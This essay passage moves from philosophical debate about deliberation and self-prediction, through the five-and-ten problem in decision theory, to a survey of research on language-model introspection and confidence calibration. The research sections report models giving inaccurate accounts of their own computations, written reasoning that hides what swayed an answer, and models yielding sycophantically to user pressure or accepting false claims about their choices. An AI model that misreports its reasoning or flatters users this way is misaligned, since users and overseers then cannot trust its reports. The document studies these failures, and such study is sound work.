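One argument for the strong version starts from the idea that the bets someone would accept show how likely she thinks an event is. Suppose the driver prefers the river road, but would take the motorway for anything over £1. If someone offers her a ticket that costs £9 and pays £10.50 if she takes the motorway, she buys it, takes the motorway and makes £1.50. She would refuse a ticket that costs £1 and pays £1.50, because a profit of 50p isn't enough to change her route. If these were bets on someone else's route, buying the first ticket would suggest that she thought the motorway at least 86 per cent likely, and refusing the second would suggest less than 67 per cent. Her bets on herself depend on how much she would gain, not on the odds, so they don't measure a probability.

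The other argument is that the probability would be useless. The driver needs to know how long each road takes and what she would see on the way. Learning that she was 70 per cent likely to take the river road wouldn't give her a reason to take it. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, complains that the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz misread him and Spohn as saying that such probabilities are contradictory. Without further assumptions, he says, he and Spohn claim that these probabilities play no useful role in deliberation. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, reaches similar conclusions from a general ban on circular choices, which he compares to the restrictions that Bertrand Russell and others adopted to avoid logical paradoxes.

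Rabinowicz criticised both arguments. James Joyce replied that Levi relied on a flawed account of how to measure belief. This seems right about the tickets, just as water still has a temperature even if the thermometer heats it and gives a bad reading. Joyce agreed that beliefs about what one will do don't justify doing it, but he thought no plausible account of agency can leave them out. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), answered many of the arguments for the thesis and suggested several uses for probabilities about what one will do. Vavova says in *Deliberation and prediction* that Hájek thinks the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory and has absurd consequences.

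Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in this literature, shows why both sides have a point. He has strong reasons to write a review but predicts that he won't, because he always procrastinates. The prediction is relevant if he is deciding whether to accept the job. If he has accepted it and is deciding whether to start writing, "I probably won't" sounds like an excuse. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) turns to happier cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. If someone offers the driver either five dollars or ten, she can be practically certain that she will take the ten. Her certainty doesn't interfere with her decision, because it comes from the same reasons she would act on.

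So the strong thesis seems too strong for people, and even the weak one is doubtful as a claim about what a deliberator can believe. But when researchers tried to specify exactly how a program should choose between five dollars and ten, they found that certainty about its own choice could lead it to choose badly.

### The five-and-ten problem

A common way to evaluate an action is to ask how likely each outcome is, given that one takes the action. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is

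P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A)

If a program is certain that it won't take the ten dollars, then P(A) and P(B and A) are both zero, and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant note that this is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of one. A program that assigned probabilities this way and knew its own code would be certain of what it was going to do.

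A program that reasons with proofs can go wrong more spectacularly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own code and the code of its world. The world pays it whatever it takes, so it gets 5 for taking 5 and 10 for taking 10. The agent works as follows:

1. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
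2. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes 5.
3. Otherwise it takes 10.

If the agent searches for a proof for long enough, it always takes the five, even though it must first prove that five is the better option.

The problem comes partly from the meaning of "if" in logic, where "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent doesn't take the 10, "if I take 10, I get 0" is true, and so is "if I take 10, I get 10".

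The other ingredient is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. One might expect a reliable system of axioms to be able to prove, about any statement P, that if P is provable then P is true. Löb showed that it can prove this only about statements that it can already prove. If □P means "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

*The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic course, sets out the conditions the system must meet. Roughly, it must recognise its own proofs and reason about them in the ordinary way. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose that S is provable. Then the system can prove "if S is provable, then P". It can also prove that S is provable, so it can prove P. We are assuming the system has shown that P is true if provable, so P is true. So if S is provable, then P is true, which is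 equivalent to S. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove S, and therefore P.

Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. Then I will find a proof of it.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, I will take the five.
3. The world will pay me 5, so the first half of P is true. I won't take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
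4. So if P is provable, P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though it contains no mistake. The agent takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten would get it nothing, and what it proved is true because it takes the five. Thinking for longer doesn't help, and because the agent never takes the ten, it never finds out what would have happened.

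*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* questions whether the argument is valid. The argument requires that the agent can prove its own search would find the proof, which is not obvious if the search has a time limit. But Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited time and memory, so a limit alone is not enough to invalidate the argument.

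Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged, because a proof can only lead the agent to take the five. In a fairer example, the agent would look for any proof about what the two actions are worth and then take the better one. If it tried short proofs first, it would quickly prove the obvious facts about this simple world and take the ten. But a spurious proof doesn't get much longer when the world is harder to predict. In a complicated enough world with the same payoffs, the agent would find the spurious proof first.

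Making the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do doesn't help much. Suppose a robot always takes the left path, and knows that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it works out what would happen if it went right, it imagines itself broken and the harm that would follow. If this is why it always goes left, its reasoning is faulty, because the right path may be perfectly good.

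Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to take five dollars instead of ten for this reason. They use the problem to show that nobody knows exactly how an agent that is part of the world should work out what would happen if it acted differently. A person who knows she will take the ten may find it absurd to imagine taking the five, but she still understands that doing so would leave her with less money.

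### Acting against the proof

One repair is to make the agent defy any proof that it won't take an option. Before comparing the options, it looks for a proof that it won't take the five and a proof that it won't take the ten. If it finds either, it immediately takes the option that the proof rules out. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes this willingness to defy proofs about oneself as necessary for avoiding spurious proofs.

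The agent should never have to follow this reckless-sounding rule. If it found a proof that it won't take the ten, it would take the ten, and the proof's conclusion would be false. So if the agent's axioms lead only to true conclusions, no such proof exists.

This also removes the spurious proof. The agent knows that the world pays 10 for taking the ten, so P ("if I take 10, I get 0") can be true only if it doesn't take the ten. A proof of P would therefore give the agent, a few lines later, a proof that it won't take the ten. It would then take the ten, making P false. As long as the first search is long enough to include those extra lines and the axioms are sound, the agent can't find a proof of P, and it takes the ten.

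Like Ismael's box, the agent acts contrary to predictions of what it will do, but only when it has proved them itself. An outside observer can follow the reasoning in the last two paragraphs and predict with certainty that the agent will take the ten, without changing what it does. The agent can't use that prediction in the same way, because the reasoning assumes that the agent's axioms are sound, which it can't prove from those axioms.

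The rule has drawbacks. If the delivery robot had faulty axioms and proved that it would never drive down the stairs, it would drive down the stairs. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a related rule for agents that work with probabilities, which makes them occasionally try other actions to learn what happens. But doing something unexpectedly can have different results from doing it routinely. They imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard. An interviewer who can read its code might overlook a theft that was a random experiment, but wouldn't hire a guard who steals routinely. The agent could therefore learn from its experiments that stealing is worthwhile, even though it would lose the job if it stole routinely.

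Other repairs limit what the agent can prove. One suggestion in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* keeps the agent's source code out of the axioms it uses to evaluate actions. A commenter there objects that this cleanly separates the decision process from everything else, a separation that a theory of agents inside the world was meant to avoid. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead weakens the rules for knowledge and belief so that Löb's theorem no longer causes trouble. Researchers still have no agreed account of what would follow if an agent did something its own code logically rules out. Functional decision theory needs such an account, but Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that even its proponents admit they don't have a satisfactory one.

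### What "could" means to a choosing process

Two writers with backgrounds in AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Gary Drescher, think this need to consider actions one won't take explains what people mean by "could".

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, starts from a simple planning program. The program lists the situations it has found a way to reach, and extends the list until it includes the goal. It has to count every available action as reachable from the start, or it would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky thinks the human brain does something similar, and that when it labels an outcome as reachable, we feel that we could bring it about. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they take this to mean that only one action is possible. This seems to contradict the feeling only because they mistake a label in their own planning for a fact about physics.

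On this account, "I could jump off the cliff" means roughly that I would end up at the bottom if I chose to jump. Yudkowsky says this can be true even if my brain will never choose to jump, which makes it physically impossible that I will. His "could" is close to McCarthy's "can", but Yudkowsky defines it by the agent's search for a plan rather than its position in the world. He adds that an agent can't know what it will choose until it has finished choosing. This claim, like Lloyd's, is too strong unless predicting a choice early counts as making it early.

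Drescher (2006) defends a similar view in *Good and Real*. Clark's review of the book quotes Drescher's definition of choice as a process of examining what would be the case if one took this or that action, and then selecting an action according to one's preferences. Drescher compares the objection that a choice wasn't real because its outcome was predetermined to the objection that a motor didn't really exert force because its turning was predetermined. In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) gives the example of an agent in a deterministic computer world that can move towards some fruit or off a cliff. The agent never goes towards the cliff because it considers what would happen if it did.

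Drescher applies this even to an agent that can see the result of a prediction about itself. In his example, a benefactor lets you take one or both of two transparent boxes. The small one contains a thousand dollars. The large one contains a million only if an accurate simulation of you, faced with a million in that box, took the large box alone. You see the million, so you have in effect seen your copy's decision. Drescher thinks you should take only the large box, because if you were going to take both, the million wouldn't be there. He concedes that this is shockingly counterintuitive, and many people would reply that the money is already there and can't disappear. Whichever view is right, you still have to decide after seeing the million.

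In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Scott Aaronson points out a difficulty for the claim that "could" marks the options a process evaluates. People never consider most of the things they could do, such as jumping off a cliff in a clown costume. The driver could have turned round at the fork and gone back to work, although she never considered it. Yudkowsky might reply that "could" covers any option the process would label as reachable if it considered it, but his account would then depend on another counterfactual.

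Incompatibilists will also object, as they would to McCarthy, that none of this amounts to free will. In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky describes the demand that a person be the ultimate source of her decisions, so that nothing in her past fully determined them. A planning program that evaluates its options doesn't meet that demand, and neither does a person if determinism is true. But the two accounts do explain why someone who accepts determinism still has a reason to think carefully. The past may already determine her decision, but it does so through her thinking, and worse thinking would have led to a worse decision.

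### What the robot can believe about its next turn

The delivery robot with full access to its code would be in much the same position. It can read that its program is deterministic and conclude that its code, data and sensor readings will together determine which way it turns. It can conclude this before it knows which way it will turn, so it doesn't need to think its choice is uncaused. This would remove the missing-cause error that Minsky expected from a machine with gaps in its self-model.

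The robot still has to treat both corridors as open, which means working out what would happen in each and choosing by comparing the results. A prediction can't replace that comparison unless someone, or some copy of the robot, has already made the comparison. If the robot ruled out the right corridor because it was certain it wouldn't turn right, it could make the same mistake as the agent that took five dollars. This doesn't settle whether the robot would feel that the choice was up to it. But it could be correct in saying both that it could turn right and that something already determined which way it would turn.

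## Language models that explain their own answers and choices

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Unlike the delivery robot with full access to its code, it normally can't read the billions of numbers that determine what it does. But if someone asks why it recommended the river road, it will still give a fluent and sensible answer. Researchers have tested whether such answers are true, and whether the model has any better way of knowing than an outsider does.

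### Learned self-description

Language models learn from the many explanations people have written of why they do things. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that this writing includes demonstrations of introspection, so a model can talk like someone who introspects whether or not it does. Developers then train the model further in how to speak about itself. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is correct, but it may just be repeating what it learned in training, and its developers could have trained it to say something false with equal confidence.

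Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that a model wasn't introspecting when it described the process behind its own "creative" writing. Many writers have described how they work, so a model could produce such a description without any information about its own process.

A true and detailed self-report is therefore not enough. An experiment also has to rule out that the model inferred the answer from general knowledge, the wording of the question or its own earlier output. A model that has just written three paragraphs about the sea can infer, as any reader could, that something is making it dwell on the sea. Philosophers call our special access to our own minds "privileged access". *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour. Most experiments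 on this subject test whether language models have anything similar.

### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own response to a prompt, such as the response's second character or whether it would favour the option that brings in more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave each model the prompt itself in a separate conversation and compared its response with its prediction.

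At first the models were about as accurate as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour improved their accuracy. GPT-4o's rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent on sets of prompts it hadn't trained on.

This could just mean that GPT-4o had learned facts about itself that anyone could learn from the same examples. So the researchers also trained other models on those examples and compared their predictions:

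| What the models predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of another model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether pressure would sway Llama 70B's answer | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama's short answers much less accurately than Llama did, and giving it more than 10,000 examples made little difference. In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4o to answer prompts more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any examples of questions about its new behaviour. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time, so they had changed at least partly in line with its behaviour.

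Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, much as the navigation program could, by computing its answer internally and then working out the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict details of longer responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since they probably can't compute a whole story before producing the first word. It would also mean that a model can predict what it will say without being able to explain why.

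The last row of the table covers questions such as "Are you sure?", which often lead models to change their answers. Users would have good reason to want a model to predict this about itself, but Llama did so no better than an outsider.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, questioned comparisons between different models, because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model and may predict itself best for that reason alone. They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Some differed from each other only in the random numbers with which their training began.

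The test used pairs of sentences like "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The researchers measured how much more probable each model made one sentence than the other, then asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model. The researchers found no such advantage on 294 pairs on which the models differed. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and comparing a model's answers with its own probabilities made no detectable difference beyond that similarity. An experiment on predicting the next word also found no evidence of privileged access.

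A near-twin is a demanding comparison because, if a model predicts itself by simulating itself, its twin would simulate nearly the same thing and should predict it nearly as well. But Song and colleagues also found that the models' answers agreed only weakly with their own probabilities, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The answers and the probabilities were both usually right about the grammar, so the models had understood the questions. The models seem to have judged sentences one way when asked and another way when producing text. This doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues' results, which came from models trained to predict themselves.

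Researchers have similarly disagreed about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Comșa and Shanahan described a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, and argued that this is a minimal case of introspection. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Song and others later found that such estimates follow the style of the text instead of the setting. When they asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real one was. Another model that read the same text could estimate the temperature just as well.

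Some newer results are more positive. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models develop privileged access to their own policies (their tendencies to respond in certain ways) without being trained to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that models can have privileged access in some tasks under favourable conditions, but that this access is unreliable.

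### Explaining an answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how one of its models adds two numbers. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which you add the units and carry the one, but it had used a different method. Lindsey cites the study as evidence that models can fail to describe their own calculations accurately.

This looks a lot like the confabulation that Nisbett and Wilson described, since the model seems to have explained its sum with a general idea of how people add. But when people explain themselves this way, their general ideas are at least about people. A language model presumably learns to add from seeing many sums, and learns to describe adding from people who explain how they do it. Its mistakes about itself may therefore tend to make it sound more human than it is.

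Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is accurate, researchers put something in the prompt that sways the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which the correct answer to every sample question in the prompt was listed first. The models followed this pattern in their own answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues studied how often written reasoning mentions a hint that changed the answer. If a model switches to the hinted answer only when it sees the hint, a complete explanation would mention the hint. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) cites this study for the finding that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what guided the answer.

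Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers denied an influence when asked about it, which is a worse fault than not mentioning it. Plunkett and colleagues note that these studies usually check what models mention unprompted, not what they could report if asked about a particular factor.

An incomplete explanation can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this by asking a second model to predict how the first will answer a slightly altered question. Sometimes the second model sees the first one's explanation of its original answer, and sometimes it sees only the answer. The measure is the difference in accuracy:

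gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that self-explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's behavior, though the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

This is good evidence that the explanations carry some information about behaviour, but not that they come from introspection. A model might correctly guess its reasons from general knowledge, as an outsider could. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether self-explanations come from introspection. It also notes that a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single run can't show whether its explanation was accurate.

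### Asking a copy

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can predict what they would have decided in other circumstances. Models that are told which side of a dispute the user is on tend to favour that side, and they can't accurately predict what they would have decided without that information. People have the same difficulty when asked to disregard something they have heard.

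The researchers then let the model send the case, without the biasing information, to a fresh copy of itself, so it could find out what it would have decided. The driver at the fork can't consult a version of herself who didn't hear the traffic report. A model can therefore know much better than a person what it would have chosen in other circumstances, although it learns this by experiment and not by introspection. The copy's decision doesn't show which facts mattered. To find that out, the model would have to send several versions of the case and compare the results.

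### Reporting what mattered in a choice

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report how much each consideration counts in their choices. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between flats. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character chose the option with the higher score:

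score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here each x is the value of an attribute, adjusted to a common scale, and each w is its weight. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. They then worked out which weights the models were actually using from new choices the models made, and asked the models in separate conversations to report those weights. Because the weights were random, and Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, the models could not guess them from common sense.

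The table shows correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The training in the second and fourth rows used correct reports of the weights as examples.

| Match between reported weights and weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned preferences, before training in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned preferences, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
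| Preferences the models already had, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences the models already had, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which hadn't learned the characters' preferences, reported weights that were almost unrelated to the learned ones (0.10 and −0.01). So the trained models weren't just making good guesses about what people like.

Training in reporting made the models' reports more accurate, not just more fluent, as the researchers found by comparing the reports with the models' choices. For the learned preferences, they trained the models on half the characters and tested them on the other half. The benefit also carried over to choices for new characters, for whom the models relied on preferences they already had. Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices between options with several attributes, so the benefit may not carry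 over to other kinds of self-knowledge, such as a model's knowledge of how it adds.

It is less clear how the models did this, and Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose flats with high ceilings may also have taught the models to say that ceilings matter, without their examining how they choose. This would be like an update that changes the delivery robot's planner and self-model together. The robot's report would then be correct, but it would stay the same if someone later changed only the planner.

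Plunkett and colleagues mention that the highest such correlation in studies of people is about 0.80, so the trained models came close. The comparison is loose, because it is between the best human result and models trained on correct reports.

Other work also suggests that training draws on something the model already has. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that a model can learn to explain itself from much less data than another model needs to learn to explain it. But training can also teach a model to give the right report without using the internal state that the report is about. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) tries to prevent this by altering the internal signals that models learn to report on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that one can pass some standard tests of describing a model's internal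 states without any access to those states.

### Inserting a thought

To check whether a model reports an internal state correctly, an experimenter has to know what the state is. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) measured a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and used them to label sentences. They then showed the model some of the labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones, which it did well. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argued in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model could have done this from the words in the sentences alone.

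Some of the labels mostly reflected whether the sentence described something morally wrong, such as telling a baby that you hate her. When Singh and colleagues replaced these with labels that still came from the activations but no longer matched right and wrong, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. For another set of labels, a simple classifier given only the words did at least as well as the model.

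Lindsey avoided this problem by changing the activations but not the words. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model answered the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed something before naming the concept, and then name the right one. If it named the concept first, it might have learned about the concept by reading its own answer.

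Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey used the most effective settings. In 100 trials where nothing was injected, it never reported an injected thought. The injected patterns also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply pushing it towards agreement.

The failures were often odd. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model once denied noticing anything and added that the ocean was calm. When he asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Even successful answers may contain invented details. When Lindsey used a pattern derived from text in capital letters, the model correctly connected it with loudness or shouting. It also called the pattern "overly intense", but nothing in the experiment suggests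 that this described anything inside the model.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open models. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably tell what it was, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". A model can therefore have good grounds for reporting that something happened and still confabulate what it was. People may sometimes do this too, as when someone correctly notices that she is in a bad mood but wrongly blames the weather.

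Singh and colleagues tested whether the models detect interference with their activations specifically, or anything unusual. In some trials they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's results, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. When the researchers offered manipulation of the prompt as a third possible answer, the models still couldn't distinguish it from an injected thought.

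The reports still have some value. Lindsey changed the activations while keeping the words the same, so a change in the answer must have depended on the activations. But that dependence could be very simple. Singh and colleagues compare it to a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeds a threshold. The delivery robot's low-battery warning works similarly. Singh and colleagues think that introspection in a strong sense requires the model to represent its own state as a state, which Lindsey accepts he hasn't shown directly. They want evidence about the mechanism inside the model, and cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) as a first step.

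*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) altered the internal workings of eight open models from seven families and asked them whether their computation had changed. None of the models did better than chance. The study compared their answers with runs in which nothing had changed, with random alterations of similar impact, and with the guesses of an observer that saw only the text. It altered several kinds of internal component, which may be one reason its results differ from Singh and colleagues'.

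More surprisingly, the eight models contained the information they needed, but their answers did not reflect it. Minsky had expected something similar when he wrote that giving a machine its inner information would be the easier part.

### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic may have found part of the reason why only some information reaches a model's reports. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) compares the model with a theory of the brain in which most processing is automatic and hidden, while a small part enters a "global workspace" that makes it available for speech and deliberate reasoning.

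To look for a similar division in a language model, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how each internal activation tends to affect what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts the model is ready to put into words. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places these concepts in a band of the model's intermediate layers.

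If Gurnee and colleagues are right, language models, like people, can talk about only part of what goes on inside them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a human example of what can't be reported, the brain circuits that adjust your posture while you read. The model that described schoolbook addition may have done its real calculation outside the part it can report, but this is only a guess. Even when a concept is ready to put into words, what the model says about itself may be false, since it could be ready to talk about carrying the one without having carried it.

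### Answers that someone else put there

In the choice-blindness experiments, people defended choices they hadn't made. Lindsey produced a similar effect in Claude Opus 4.1. He showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but wrote the answer for it (for example, "bread"). When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident.

When Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and it made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" only after the answer, had much less effect.

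This fits Wegner and Wheatley's theory of the feeling of will surprisingly well, because the injected pattern supplied something like a matching thought shortly before the answer. The model's mistake is also evidence that it had some access to its earlier state. The text was identical with and without the injection, so the model must have relied on something else when it claimed the word as its own.

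Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested choice blindness in people and language models by having both choose between two AI-written answers. On some trials, Wu showed the 50 people the answer they had rejected and asked them to explain why they preferred it. They noticed only 9 per cent of 200 swaps. Wu let each model choose and give its reasons, then calmly remarked that it had preferred the other answer and asked why. Nine of the 15 models accepted this false claim at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33 per cent of the time.

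Most of the models did far better than the people, but they could reread their choice and reasons in the conversation, while the people saw only the swapped answer. When Wu had the models state their choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false remark 51.7 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models, while six still almost never accepted the remark. Wu concluded that detection often depends on matching text rather than on real self-monitoring.

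In another condition, Wu described the models' choices correctly but pressed them to change their minds. The median model gave in 91.4 per cent of the time. This makes it hard to tell whether a model that defends a swapped answer has confabulated. Confabulation is sincere, but a model that has learned to agree with users might defend the answer without believing in any sense that it chose it.

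## Language models that estimate whether they will succeed

A language model that misdescribes how it reached an answer might still estimate accurately how likely the answer is to be right. The same is often true of people. A driver may not know how she recognises her own street and still be right to feel certain that it is hers. Researchers can test such judgements by asking people or models to predict how well they will do, then comparing the predictions with the results.

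### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives each answer a confidence of 80 per cent. If eight answers are right, the model is perfectly calibrated. If five are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points, its average confidence minus the percentage it got right.

Even the perfectly calibrated model doesn't show which two of its answers are wrong. That requires discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer has more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. AUROC is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for none. The table compares three imaginary models that each get eight out of ten questions right.

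| | Confidence in the eight right answers | Confidence in the two wrong answers | Average confidence | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% for all | 80% for both | 80% | 0.5 |
| Model B | 99% for all | 98% for both | 98.8% | 1 |
| Model C | 90% for six, 50% for two | 90% for one, 50% for the other | 78% | 0.63 |

Model B is badly overconfident, but anyone with a record of its past answers could learn that its answer is wrong when it estimates "98 per cent". Nobody could correct model A this way, because it gives the same estimate for every answer. Poor calibration is therefore much easier to fix from outside than poor discrimination.

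### How well people judge themselves

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) describe three forms of overconfidence that psychologists have found in people. People can overestimate how well they did, wrongly think they did better than others, or be too sure that a belief is true. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1977 that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

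This "hard-easy effect" can arise without vanity. Someone who says she is 75 per cent sure of every answer will look overconfident on a test where she gets half of them right and underconfident on one where she gets nearly all of them right. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy and changes less than accuracy does when the questions get harder.

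The dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect involves a similar argument. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic were on average at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd. They argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice their mistakes. Krueger and Mueller replied in 2002 that two other facts could produce the same pattern. Most people think they are somewhat above average, and test scores depend partly on luck, so the lowest scorers include many who were unlucky.

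Both sides accept that low scorers overestimate themselves. They disagree about whether low scorers are also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (discrimination). Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths ran large replications in 2021 and found some support for Kruger and Dunning on this point.

People can also misjudge work they have just finished. In 2025 the research organisation METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to reduce their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use the tools. Each programmer did a given task only once, either with or without access to the tools, so she had to guess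 how long it would have taken under the other condition. Newer tools may have a different effect on speed.

### Four ways to measure a model's confidence

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If a question has lettered options, researchers can use the probability of the token "B" as the model's confidence in option B. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), Jiang, Araki and colleagues tested three early models this way and found them poorly calibrated.

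Asking the model for a percentage is simpler, but it can give a different result. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models typically gave their confidence as 90 to 100 per cent, whether their answers were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high, but exceeded 80 per cent significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

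This is not a general rule. Michael and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated percentages for three models and found that the stated percentages were often slightly better calibrated. They think this is probably because token probabilities aren't designed to measure whether an answer is correct overall, whereas a stated percentage lets the model take more into account. They also warn that the comparison isn't quite fair to token probabilities, because the models reasoned in writing first. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is very likely to come next, even if the reasoning was doubtful.

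Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Someone who saw only one of those dates might have believed it, but the disagreement shows that the model was guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence that a model knows the answer, because it can repeat the same mistake every time.

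Researchers can also train a probe, a small program that uses a model's activations to estimate whether the model's answer will be right. The model may have no access to the probe's result. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) argues that we should test a model's judgement of its own confidence by the answers it gives when asked, not by what an observer can infer about it. That seems right if we want to know whether the model can evaluate itself, but the observer's estimate may be more useful if we only want to know when to trust the model.

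### What the early models knew

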